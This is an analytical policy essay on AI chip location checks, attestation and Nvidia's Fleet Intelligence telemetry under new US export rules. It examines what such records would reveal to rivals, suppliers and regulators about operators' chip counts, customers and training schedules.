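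However, a launch count is a poor guide to size. CloudPundit's *Speculating on Amazon's capacity* (2009) pointed out that many instances were short-lived because customers' software could start and stop them automatically. Carlin (2010) made the same point in *Some insight into the number of instances Nova needs to spin up*, a message to the mailing list for OpenStack, which is open-source software for building clouds. He said about 3% of the EC2 instances launched through CloudKick, a server management company, were still running, compared with about 80% of the cloud servers at Rackspace, a competitor of Amazon. A physical chip keeps its identity for life and operators replace very few, so a count of device identities comes much closer to installed capacity than Rosen's count did.

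People still used his numbers. Carlin took the launch counts as a target for how fast OpenStack would have to create and delete servers to match Amazon. Others wanted to know what Amazon earned. Randy Bias of Cloudscaling built a rough model that estimated EC2's revenue from its size and usage, and Data Center Knowledge's *EC2 Running 40,000 Servers* reported his figures of 40,000 servers and $220 million to $260 million in annual revenue. Bias credited the server count to two sources, not to the IDs, but his method of estimating revenue would work just as well with a count of chips.

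Amazon moved to longer IDs in 2016. AWS's *Longer Format for EC2 Resource IDs* (2016) attributes the change to the service's growth and doesn't mention secrecy. Chip makers can avoid Amazon's original mistake by using long random numbers as device identities. An outsider then can't estimate how many devices there are by subtracting one identity from another, and has to rely on overlaps between samples instead. Someone with the full log can still count the devices.

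### From chips to computing capacity

A chip count is a poor guide to computing power unless the chip models are also known. An attestation reveals the model because the verifier must know it to compare the chip's firmware with an approved version.

US export rules already include a measure, total processing performance (TPP), that can be used to convert chip models into computing capacity. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. Adding up the TPP of every chip in a building gives the building's capacity.

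Since November 19, 2026, some operators have had to add up their own computing capacity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's summary of a new BIS rule, explains that an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. The rule combines the capacity of data centers that are networked to operate as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several buildings.

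A fleet's total TPP depends on its mix of chip models as well as the number of chips. A fleet of 9,000 H100s and 1,000 B200s has a total TPP of 180 million. With the proportions reversed, the same number of chips has a total of 340 million. A rival who learned only the count could misjudge total TPP by a factor of nearly two.

A rival lab would want to know a competitor's cluster size and growth because they limit the size of the model the competitor can train. Running at a third of peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Knowing the capacity lets the rival rule out a much larger training run, though it can't tell whether the competitor will use all its chips for one model. Growth data also helps the rival estimate when a bigger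 run could start. If one site adds several thousand chips in March, that could be in about April.

Cluster size and growth are close to what some regulators want to know. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) says that chip monitoring could make private development of the largest models more visible, and warns that the same tools could be used to surveil legitimate users. Visibility into private model development would be at least as valuable to a competitor as to a regulator.

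An operator's suppliers would have other uses for the numbers. A cooling supplier that knows a customer has thousands of chips it can't yet run will not offer its best price. A chip maker would learn from a count by operator who ended up with the chips it sold through resellers. If the records covered several makers' chips, it would also learn how much of each operator's business had gone to a competitor.

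A landlord can already see how much electricity a neocloud tenant uses in its building, but not what the tenant has elsewhere. If the records show that nearly all of the tenant's chips are in that building, the landlord knows that moving would interrupt almost the whole business. It can then raise the rent at renewal with some confidence that the tenant will stay.

Investors could estimate a neocloud's revenue the way Bias did in 2009, but more accurately, because a neocloud earns most of its money by renting out chips. Multiplying the number of chips by the rental price and the share of hours sold gives a fair estimate. If the number of chips stops growing in the middle of a quarter, anyone who sees the records, lawfully or not, will know weeks before other shareholders.

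### What operators already report

Most operators don't have to send the US government regular counts of their chips. The exception has been operators in the Data Center Validated End User program, which BIS created in October 2024 to let vetted foreign data centers receive chips without a separate license for each shipment.

The 2024 text of BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* required each approved data center to report its current inventory every January and July, including when the chips arrived and who received them. Each data center also had to describe how it used its computing power and list its customers. The arrival dates are enough to plot the growth in deliveries, with a lag of up to six months. Part of the record is public, since BIS said it would list each approved data center's name and location in the regulations themselves.

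A January 2025 regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required much more detail. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduces the reporting terms as they stood in August 2026. Twice a year, a member would have reported the number of chips of each type at every facility, along with the facility's total computing power. The reports would have covered chips that had arrived but were not yet installed, and chips lost to damage, failure, relocation or resale. A company with approval to operate in many countries would also have had to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries, and to report any data center it planned in a new country.

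BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that also set the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. It is less clear whether the original 2024 program survived. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, writes that the November rule removed the Data Center Validated End User framework from the regulations. But the program is three months older than the Diffusion Rule, and BIS's summary mentions only the rescission of the Diffusion Rule. If Gayed is right, the only regular inventory that Avellar and Grunewald could identify no longer exists.

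The November rule also led to a new set of reports. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts shipments to companies with US headquarters if the exporter files reports. According to Gayed, the reports are monthly and began on December 1, 2026. If they state quantities for each buyer, a year of them will show how quickly every American cloud company is adding chips in those countries, even without location pings.

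Companies from elsewhere don't get the exemption, so they or their suppliers must apply for a license and state the quantity before the chips ship. BIS will therefore learn of a Malaysian neocloud's plans in advance, but will learn only of deliveries to an American competitor operating nearby.

### Is size a secret?

Many operators who object to being counted also boast about their size. OpenAI and its partners promoted Stargate, their data center program, as a $500 billion, 10-gigawatt project. Big companies give such figures to impress investors, customers and recruits. It is hard to argue that leaking the total capacity of a large campus would do much harm.

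Public estimates of cluster size are based on roughly how many megawatts a building can use, and they are much less precise than a chip count. Even if the capacity in Epoch AI's database is exactly right, Epoch is so unsure what share of the world total the database covers that its upper estimate of that total is about 2.6 times its lower one. There may be no public estimate for a neocloud in a rented hall. A ping system would give the record holder the exact number of chips in that hall and update it with every round of checks.

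Power capacity in megawatts also doesn't show which chips a company uses. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and a B200 up to about 1,000, but the B200's TPP is more than twice as high, so it provides over one and a half times as much peak computing per watt. Two companies can both truthfully advertise 100 megawatts even though one has far more computing power, and the one with older chips has no reason to disclose the difference.

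Idle stock is even harder to see from outside. Suppose an operator has announced that an 8,000-chip cluster will open in March. Someone who can compare the operator's delivery records with its ping log might see the following.

| End of month | Chips delivered so far | Chips that have answered a check | Delivered but not running |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| February | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
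| March | 8,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| April | 8,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| May | 8,000 | 7,500 | 500 |

The chips arrived on time, but three quarters of them were idle for two months. The operator must have been short of something else, probably power, cooling or network equipment. If the chips are B200s that need about 2 kilowatts each, including their share of the servers and cooling, the idle equipment is worth around $300 million by Epoch AI's cost model.

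A satellite photograph taken in April would show a finished building. A half-yearly inventory like the one in the 2024 program would list 8,000 chips and their arrival dates, but not the delay unless the operator chose to mention it. Only the ping log records when the chips started responding, and someone has to compare it with the delivery records to notice the delay.

Evidence that a cluster is behind its announced schedule is probably the most commercially damaging information in the records, because it contradicts what the company has said. Customers whose contracts start in March would want to know, as would a lender that accepted the chips as collateral. A competitor's sales staff could call those customers before the operator did. Some of this information eventually becomes public anyway, because listed companies have to explain missed targets to their shareholders, but a privately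 owned neocloud may never have to.

Chips that fail to respond may be running normally behind a broken connection, or an operator may be holding back a few hundred as spares. Treating every unresponsive chip as a sign of trouble would be unfair to careful operators, who keep more spares than careless ones.

Unannounced expansion is the other real secret. A company building its own campus can't hide it for long, but when a company rents space, the first outside sign of a new location may be a license application, a registry entry or replies from a few chips. If 16 chips belonging to a Singaporean neocloud start replying from Jakarta, the company is probably testing a rack there before it opens for business. A rival who learned of it that week would have time to approach the same customers, and perhaps to rent the rest of the data hall.

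## What the records show about customers

A ping check can't supply the names of a neocloud's customers, which a rival would need to approach them. The check shows that a particular chip responded from somewhere near Jakarta, but not who owned the chip that day, who was renting it or whose work it was doing. Several companies can be involved with one chip, and each kind of record covers different ones.

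### Buyer, owner, operator, tenant and end user

For example, a Singapore reseller might buy a chip from a distributor and sell it to a leasing company, which still holds the title. A Malaysian neocloud leases the chip and runs it in a rented hall in Johor. A software firm rents time on the chip from the neocloud to run a chatbot for a bank. The reseller is the buyer, the leasing company the owner, the neocloud the operator, the software firm the tenant, and the bank the end user.

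The chip maker may never have dealt with the company that runs a given chip. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, as Avellar and Grunewald note, but when a chip is sold through a distributor and a reseller, the customer on Nvidia's invoice is a company that will never run it.

The term "end user" is confusing because on export paperwork it means the foreign company that receives and uses the hardware. In the Johor example that company is the neocloud, so an official file can list an end user without mentioning the bank or the software firm. Avellar and Grunewald's "end-user verification" covers both companies that acquire chips and companies that only get access to them. The table below calls the company on the export paperwork the approved end user.

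| Record | Parties it names | Parties someone could infer from it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation or ping result | None | Operator, from the network address |
| Chip registry entry | Buyer or owner; in some designs the approved end user | Operator, from the site |
| Export license application | Buyer and approved end user | Operator, if different |
| Operator's customer check | Tenant and its parent companies | End users, if the tenant resells computing time |
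| Tenant's request to verify a chip | None, unless the tenant logs in | Tenant, from the network address |

Only the operator's customer check routinely names tenants. Until November 2026, US export rules gave most foreign operators no direct duty to make one.

### The remote-access rule

The law firm Wiley describes the old position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was outside the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia. (Morrison Foerster notes that BIS now makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of some past arrangements of this kind.)

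The rule in force since November 19, 2026 brings controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipment, which was BIS's stated aim (BIS 2026). It requires a license for chips knowingly sent to a data center that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted customers. BIS reviews these license applications case by case. Restricted customers include companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company counts as one. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a January 2025 note by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

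Nvidia sells chips of the B200's generation in racks of 72, so four full racks stay under the threshold and a fifth goes over it. Morrison Foerster's summary suggests that the computing power of all restricted customers counts toward one total. Two Chinese companies that each rent 400 H100s would together use about 12,700,000 TPP, although each alone is about halfway to the threshold. An operator can calculate this total only if it has identified both companies. The firm describes the threshold and the method for calculating the total as key issues for public comment, which closes on January 19, 2027.

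BIS says data centers must perform "robust due diligence on their customers". To comply, an operator needs to find out several things about a customer:

- where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and who owns or controls it directly or indirectly;
- how much computing power it receives, in TPP, across all linked data centers (those networked to operate as one);
- whether it passes any of that power on to somebody else, because indirect access also counts;
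- what it uses the power for, if the operator wants to rely on the exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

A tenant from Toronto also has to disclose who owns it, since the operator can't rule out a Chinese parent company without checking. Export lawyers were already telling chip sellers to check ownership. In June, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), a trade-law blog post, advised exporters to trace the ultimate owners of their customers, wherever the customers operate.

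The answers can go out of date. If a data center crosses the threshold after its chips have arrived, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a license then. Avellar and Grunewald say that screening customers works before an export but can't serve as ongoing monitoring. They also describe a "compute provisioning audit", which would examine how much capacity a cloud company has supplied to its customers. They consider such audits more invasive than screening, and nobody yet uses them for export control. But even without an audit, an operator that must notice when its restricted customers cross a threshold will have to keep a running total for each of them.

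Operators that were already over the threshold need a license by February 17, 2027 to continue. Others may reorganize to stay under it. Because linked data centers count together toward the threshold, Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to restricted customers from the rest. That would make the total easier to calculate, but it would also put the Chinese business at its own site. If a building serves only Chinese companies, anyone who knows this can measure that business by counting chips in the ping log, without seeing a customer list.

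According to BIS's summary of the rule, operators must investigate their customers but do not have to send BIS a regular list of them. An operator that needs a license because of restricted customers will have to tell BIS about those customers. The only regular reports in the summary are those required for American companies in Malaysia and four other countries to receive chips without a license. The supplier of an American cloud company in Johor will therefore report the company's chip purchases, but not the tenants who later use the chips.

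BIS has asked for more under other programs. When BIS opened its 2024 program for approved foreign data centers, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give detailed information about their customers before the agency would approve a site. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires recipients of certain chips in China to screen the people who use the chips remotely.

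### Chip sellers who want the names

Chip sellers have their own reasons to ask about a cloud company's tenants. BIS guidance that predates the remote-access rule lists red flags for diversion, including a cloud company that can't affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. Avellar and Grunewald explain that such a red flag obliges the seller to inquire, and that an exporter may not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information. A neocloud therefore tends to share what it knows about its tenants with its suppliers.

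Reported limits on Chinese customers tightened quickly in November 2026. On November 3, Stan (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Nvidia was telling data center partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies (*Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). On November 26, Stan (2026) relayed a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips would not supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese firms (*Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*).

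*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that neoclouds must name their customers and state each one's capacity needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. Nvidia can also reclaim chips if the data center falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the terms, so the details may differ somewhat.

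A neocloud could show that it met the 51% condition with one audited percentage, and a ban on Chinese tenants needs only a yes or no from an auditor the seller trusts. A list of every customer and its capacity needs gives the seller much more information than it needs to check either condition. The list probably serves a partly commercial purpose, because chips are scarce and a seller wants to know that orders reflect real demand. If a lab asks three neoclouds to quote for the same 1,000 chips, it may appear on all three lists, and Nvidia can avoid counting its demand three times. Nvidia then also knows that the lab is seeking competing quotes, which each neocloud can only guess.

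### When a tenant checks a rented chip

A tenant can also reveal itself by sending a rented chip's attestation to the chip maker's online service for checking. The service receives the chip's identity and a return internet address, along with the time the request arrives. The exchange doesn't require the service to keep these details, but web servers commonly log them.

The network address Nvidia sees when it verifies a chip's evidence depends on the setup. If the tenant's staff send the evidence from their office network, the address points to the tenant. If a program on the rented machine sends it, the address belongs to the neocloud. If the request goes through Intel's verification service, Nvidia sees a request from Intel, and Intel sees where it came from. A service that requires an account or access key can recognize the tenant wherever the request originates.

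None of this applies to a tenant that checks the signature itself against saved copies of the manufacturer's data.

### A quiet deal

Suppose a Canadian AI lab rents 1,000 H100s for six months from a Malaysian neocloud that runs 4,000 of them in Johor. The lab has not announced that it is training a new model, and the contract is confidential. At $2.50 per chip per hour, the deal is worth about $11 million.

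The lab does not appear in the ping log, the registry or the delivery records, and another year of pings would not change that. Joining the ping log to the registry identifies the 4,000 chips, their owner and their site, and the delivery records add arrival dates. A rival could rent machines from the neocloud and estimate the size of the fleet by capture-recapture. If it also had the ping log, it might notice that 4,000 chips respond but only about 3,000 ever seem to be for rent. It could then conclude that somebody has reserved 1,000 chips, without knowing who.

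The verification log can reveal the customer's name. If the lab's staff verify all 1,000 chips every morning from their Montreal office, the log will list 1,000 chip identities next to a network address that public databases connect to the lab. The registry links those identities to the neocloud, which exposes the deal. The number of different chips gives the size of the contract, and the first and last requests give its approximate dates. Since the neocloud has 4,000 chips in all, the records also show that one customer takes a quarter of its capacity.

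Nvidia might not need a registry to link neoclouds to their customers. Its Fleet Intelligence service links each chip to the neocloud that runs it, and its attestation service may link the same chip to a tenant's address. Nvidia can hold both sets of records, so company policy would determine whether it combines them.

The lab could avoid this exposure by sending its requests from the rented machines, since the log would then show the neocloud's address, and joining it to the registry would lead back to the neocloud. The lab has no such defense against the customer list. If the neocloud named the lab and its need for 1,000 chips when it placed an order, Nvidia learned of the deal before the lab had verified any chips.

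### What a customer list is worth

Customer names alone are the least valuable part of the records, because few companies rent chips by the thousand and every neocloud's sales staff can already guess most of them. The sales staff don't know which provider each customer has signed with, for how many chips, or until when. A rival that knows a lab's contract ends in August can make an offer in June, and can use the contract's size to decide how much capacity to reserve.

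Customer concentration matters most in negotiations. A lab that rents 1,000 chips from a neocloud may not know that the neocloud has only 4,000. If it finds out, it can ask for a discount at renewal with some confidence, because the neocloud would struggle to replace a quarter of its business. Lenders are less of a worry, because a lender that accepts customer contracts as security will have read them before it lends.

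The records could also hurt the lab. From the size and length of the contract, a competitor could roughly estimate the most computation the lab could be using to train a model there, in this case about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The lab's usual cloud provider would learn that the lab had taken a large job elsewhere. Both would have to guess how much other computing power the lab has, but a guess may be enough for them to change a price or launch a product sooner.

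The harm also depends on who holds the list. Nvidia, unlike BIS, sells chips, so it could offer the lab a better deal through another neocloud or send scarce chips to the neoclouds whose customers it most wants to please. Faisal observes that while demand exceeds supply, chip allocation decides which neoclouds grow. A neocloud that refuses to hand over its list risks getting no chips, so its agreement is weak evidence that it has no objection.

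Nvidia has also invested in some neoclouds. In September 2025 CoreWeave, an American neocloud in which Nvidia already held shares, disclosed that Nvidia had agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others, in an arrangement with an initial value of $6.3 billion. A CoreWeave competitor that sends Nvidia its customer list is giving it to a company that profits when CoreWeave wins those customers. Nvidia has a good reason not to misuse the list, since it sells to both companies and other neoclouds would soon stop trusting it. But a neocloud that loses a customer after submitting its list cannot easily tell whether the list contributed to the loss.

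The conflict would be sharper if the record holder competed with the tenant. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud and trains its own models. If it verified its chips in other companies' data centers, it could learn how much computing power a rival lab renting them was using. The lab would have reason to prefer an independent verifier even if Google promised to keep the logs from its researchers, because the lab could not check that Google had kept the promise.

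### What public companies already disclose

Much of this information is already public for publicly traded companies. CoreWeave disclosed in its 2025 prospectus that Microsoft had provided 62% of its 2024 revenue, and that its two largest customers together had provided 77%. In September 2025 Nebius, an Amsterdam-based neocloud, announced that Microsoft would rent $17.4 billion of capacity through 2031. Neoclouds publicize such deals because a famous customer reassures investors. For contracts of this size, a leaked customer list would do little damage, though it might reveal chip counts and exact sites.

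Smaller deals get much less publicity. US accounting rules require a public company to report any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, but let it leave out the customer's name. A privately owned neocloud may never publish the figure. The Canadian lab's $11 million would be far too small to show up in a large cloud company's accounts, and it could be a small private neocloud's biggest contract without outsiders knowing.

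Nvidia itself uses the accounting rule. In its report for the quarter that ended in July 2025, it disclosed that two direct customers together provided 39% of its revenue, and called them Customer A and Customer B. Its direct customers include distributors and server builders, so naming the two might not have shown who was running the chips.

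## What the records show about when the chips are working

A chip's reply to a ping check shows only that the chip had power and a network connection at that moment. The chip may be training a model, serving a chatbot or doing nothing. But the systems that verify chips can also produce other signals, some of which show when a large job started and when it broke down.

### Three signals

| Signal | What usually sets its timing | What a reader can learn about the work |
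|---|---|---|
| Bare ping | The verifier's schedule | The chip was on and connected |
| Attestation | A machine starting up, a new secure session, or a schedule | When jobs started, and which chips started together |
| Continuous telemetry | A fixed interval, often a minute or less | How hard each chip worked, when it stopped, and often what kind of work it did |

A ping reveals the least because its timing doesn't depend on the chip's work. A month of prompt replies shows little more than that the site has reliable power and a good connection.

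Chips often attest when a job starts. A tenant's software may check each chip before opening a secure session and sending confidential data. If the job crashes and restarts, the software has to open new secure sessions, and the chips attest again. The log of these checks therefore shows when the job started and restarted.

Telemetry arrives whether or not anything has happened. It can show a job slowing down or moving to other chips without a restart. It also shows when a job ends, which usually triggers no attestation.

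### A week of restarts

Suppose several tenants rent the 10,000 chips at a site, and every new secure session triggers an attestation. One week's log has three bursts, on Monday morning, early Wednesday and late Saturday, and in each one the same 4,000 chips attest within ten minutes.

The most likely explanation for the three bursts is one large job that started or restarted on Monday and then restarted twice more. Separate small jobs would not start together three times on the same chips. A firmware update across the site could cause a burst, but it would also change the firmware hashes in the attestations. A power failure would probably affect some of the other 6,000 chips too.

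The identities can suggest why a run stopped. If Wednesday's burst has 3,992 of Monday's chips and 8 new ones, the operator has probably replaced a broken server, since AI servers commonly hold eight chips. If all 4,000 are the same, a software fault may have stopped the run, or the lab may have stopped it to change something.

Three restarts in a week would be few for a training run on 4,000 chips. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a job on 4,000 chips would stop about 15 times a week. If its log shows only three bursts, either the run probably went very smoothly or the system probably reuses its old sessions after most interruptions.

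Now suppose the verifier instead checks every chip once a day, at a random time. The number of checks that fall in any ten-minute window is then about

4,000 × 10 / 1,440 ≈ 28

whatever the chips are doing. The bursts disappear, and as long as the machines stay on, a reader of the log can't tell a restart from an ordinary Wednesday.

Even randomly timed checks can reveal when an operator reboots all its chips. If each of 4,000 chips is checked once a day and a reboot takes them all offline for ten minutes, about 28 replies in a row will be missing, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Checking each chip once a month would cut the expected number of missing replies to about one, and one missing reply looks like routine network trouble.

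An operator that chose the times could hide its jobs equally well, for example by having every chip attest at noon on Mondays. But a smuggler that chose the times could make sure its chips were in the right place every Monday. Regulators therefore have their own reason to want random checks, so here their interests mostly match those of honest operators.

### What Fleet Intelligence sends to Nvidia

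Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which non-US neoclouds must now use, produces all three kinds of signal through its agent, a program that operators install on their servers.

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the agent gathers. Some of it describes the machine, including its name, public network address, software versions, every chip's serial number, and its last startup time. The rest is more than 50 recurring readings, including power draw, temperature, memory use, errors, utilization, and the amount of data each chip exchanges with its neighbors.

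If the records show that 500 servers with eight chips each started within the same ten minutes, a reader can infer a mass reboot from the start-up times alone, just as they could from a burst of attestations.

Nvidia's *Configuration*, a guide to the agent's settings, gives the timing.

| What the agent sends | Default interval | What the operator can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Health data and readings | 1 minute | 1 second to 24 hours; can leave the readings out |
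| Inventory | 1 hour | 5 minutes or longer, or off |
| Attestation | 24 hours | 5 minutes or longer, or off |

With the default settings, a site of 4,000 chips sends about 5.8 million values a day for power draw alone. It sends 4,000 attestations.

A daily attestation reveals much less than one at every restart, but the guide doesn't specify when the 24 hours begin. If each agent counts from when it started, servers that rebooted together will keep attesting at about the same time, and the log will show for days afterward which ones they were.

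According to Nvidia's developer blog, attestation works on the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and on the newer Vera Rubin, but the older H100 sends telemetry without it. An operator with H100s therefore gives Nvidia the more sensitive data without getting cryptographic proof of identity.

The agent keeps its data on the server for 24 hours by default. Nvidia's cloud keeps it for 365 days unless the customer changes the period, according to Nvidia's *Settings*. The guide gives no upper or lower limit for the period and doesn't explain what happens to data that Nvidia has already copied for other purposes. One such purpose is to help predict failures, for which the service will gather "anonymous signals and other metadata around faults and errors" from all its users, according to the developer blog. Nvidia doesn't describe how it makes them anonymous.

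A tenant can also share its fleet's data with its cloud provider to get problems fixed faster, as Nvidia's guide *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* explains. The tenant grants this access for its whole organization, and the guide describes no narrower option. A lab that rents from two neoclouds should find out, before sharing data with one, whether that neocloud will also see its machines at the other.

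In these guides, the customer downloads a report and gives it to the auditor. None of the guides lists BIS as a user of the service. Nvidia's *Reports* describes an inventory file that Nvidia signs so that anyone can confirm the service produced it and nobody has altered it. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* lists the fields, which include each machine's city and coordinates, network addresses, chip serial numbers, and the times of its enrollment and latest integrity check. The fields do not include power or utilization.

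Separating location from usage is sensible because it lets an auditor check where the chips are without learning how busy they have been. The file still contains some timing information. A customer can request a list of the machines that were active during any chosen period, so an auditor who asked for one report per day could reconstruct when machines joined and left the fleet. The customer's retention setting has no effect on copies the auditor already holds.

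Much less is known about access inside Nvidia. The company holds the telemetry because it runs the service, but its guides don't cover which employees can open a customer's data, for what reasons, or whether the customer would find out. The trade publication TechSpot assumed that Nvidia could at least see chips turning up where they are not allowed. Nvidia is also reorganizing its compliance work. It is looking for a chief compliance officer from outside the company and creating the post of vice president for intelligence and national security, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia has not said whether these offices will use the telemetry.

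An operator can check what leaves its servers by reading the agent's code or, as the developer blog suggests, by writing sample output to a local file. But Nvidia describes only the agent as open source, so an outsider can't check in the same way what happens to the data in Nvidia's cloud.

An operator can also turn off the agent's readings while keeping its inventory and attestations, and an example in Nvidia's configuration guide shows how to turn off the component that does detailed profiling. Nvidia's *Usage* describes how to collect data into local files without a connection, and how to remove a machine from the service, after which the agent stops sending anything. These options suit a service that customers join by choice. The guides don't specify which of them a neocloud may use if it has to run the service to get chips, and that matters more to its privacy than the default settings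 do.

### Telling training from inference

Training a large model and answering users' questions (inference) load the chips differently. In training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, stop to exchange results, and then calculate again. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes how the whole site's power draw swings up and down because one phase of each round uses much more power than the next. The swings grow with the size of the job and are big enough to worry electricity companies.

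Inference consists of many separate requests, so there is no reason for the load on the chips to rise and fall together within seconds. The total load tends to follow users' waking hours. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel et al., 2024) compared production clusters and found that training peaked at 97% of the power set aside for it and inference at 79%.

Other experiments have tried to identify the model itself. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning* (Weiss et al., 2022) trained standard classifiers on readings from a research cluster at MIT, including chip power, utilization, memory and temperature. The classifiers had to recognize which of a list of known model designs each job was running. The best were right more than 95% of the time, about five percentage points better than earlier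 attempts on the same data.

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2022), Maia and colleagues held a $3 magnetic sensor near a graphics chip's power cable while the chip ran a model once. From the sensor's signal, without access to the machine's software, they could work out the sequence of the model's layers and much about their sizes.

Neither experiment shows that Nvidia could identify a lab's unreleased model from Fleet Intelligence. The MIT classifiers chose from a list of designs they had already seen, and the cluster recorded about ten readings a second, while the Fleet Intelligence agent takes one a minute by default. The magnetic sensor picked up much faster changes. A power reading taken once a minute will miss most of the swings that Choukse and colleagues describe. Their paper also tests ways to smooth out the swings, which protects the grid but would also make a training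 run harder to recognize from its power draw.

But anyone with the agent's full set of readings hardly needs a classifier, because several of the readings measure the work directly. One gives the share of time that a chip's tensor cores, the circuits for matrix arithmetic, spend on low-precision integers, and Nvidia recommends it for understanding "quantized inference workloads". Another gives the traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between neighboring chips. Nvidia associates this traffic with jobs that use many chips. If 4,000 chips show heavy traffic between them and near-constant tensor activity for five weeks, then all go idle in the same minute, someone was almost certainly training a large model and something stopped it.

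Total energy use can help distinguish tenants. Nvidia's stated reason for collecting it is to understand "which workloads or tenants consume the most power over time", which is ordinary cost accounting for an operator. The readings don't include a tenant's name, but anyone who knows which machines a tenant rents can work out that tenant's energy use.

The telemetry shows that the chips were busy and roughly how they were used, but not what the model learned. The listed readings don't include prompts, training files, model weights or job names. TechSpot notes that Nvidia handles job scheduling in a separate product, Base Command.

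### What a rival could do with the schedule

Cluster size gives a rival only an upper limit on the computation in a competitor's training run, but a schedule of when the chips are working shows how much of that capacity went into one job. For example, 4,000 H100s running at a third of their peak speed perform about 1.1 × 10²³ operations a day, so a rival who knows when the run started can calculate that it will pass 10²⁵ operations after about three months.

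A rival that knows when a training run ended can roughly estimate when the new model will launch. Labs usually need time after the main run for further training and safety testing, so if a run ended in June, the rival might expect a new model in the fall. The rival could then bring its own release forward, or hold back a price cut until the new model appeared.

A run can also end because it failed, and the chips' next job helps show whether a run succeeded or failed. After a successful run, the lab will probably divide the chips among smaller jobs, such as testing. After a failure, the same 4,000 chips may restart the run together a few days later. A competitor who recognized this pattern would know that the new model was likely to be late, perhaps before the lab's customers did.

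Labs publicize some of their training activity themselves. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2024 that Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s. But labs don't announce crashes partway through a run, and for classified work, even the start of a run may be secret.

For a neocloud, the sensitive number is how many hours its chips are busy. For chips rented by the hour, busy time is a good guide to the share of hours sold, which an outsider needs to estimate revenue. If a neocloud offers 4,000 chips at $2.50 an hour, full use would bring in about $21.6 million a quarter, and 60% use about $13 million. The estimate fails for chips under long contracts, because those customers pay even when the chips are idle.

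Records of frequent crashes would hurt a neocloud too. A rival that learned that a tenant's job restarts far more often than similar jobs elsewhere could offer that tenant a more reliable cluster. The comparison may be unfair, since the tenant's own software causes some of the crashes, but the neocloud would have to explain this to a customer who had already heard the restart rate.

Inference telemetry shows how well a product is doing. A chatbot company whose chips are busier every month is probably gaining users, and the hours of heaviest use suggest where they live. If the load falls by a fifth in the week after a competitor's launch, an observer can estimate how many customers switched before either company publishes a figure.

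### Does a location duty bring telemetry with it?

The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, argues that the operational data companies like Nvidia collect from customers is "far more invasive" than any location data the bill would require. It says that if companies accept monitoring of "power patterns that could reveal AI training schedules" for commercial reasons, they can accept a check that a chip is within a 50-mile radius. It adds that the software for ping checks couldn't see which models the chips are training or what data they process.

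Minute-by-minute readings reveal a great deal more about the work than a daily ping, which reveals almost nothing. But the readings put an operator at risk only when someone else holds them. An operator can monitor its own chips without sending the results to anyone, and TechSpot points out that Nvidia's older tool, Data Center GPU Manager, does this locally.

Some operators chose to share their telemetry. Nvidia developed the service with feedback from early users, including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN, and Lambda's chief scientist praised it for warning of failures early. A company may find sharing its telemetry worthwhile if it gets fewer breakdowns in return.

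Critics worry that the choice will disappear, and that a duty to report location will become a duty to report everything the same software collects. This has partly happened already, without a law. When Fleet Intelligence was voluntary, TechSpot thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia's November requirement removes that option for non-US neoclouds, but the service they must install sends telemetry as well as location by default. Requiring a location-only agent would also have addressed TechSpot's objection.

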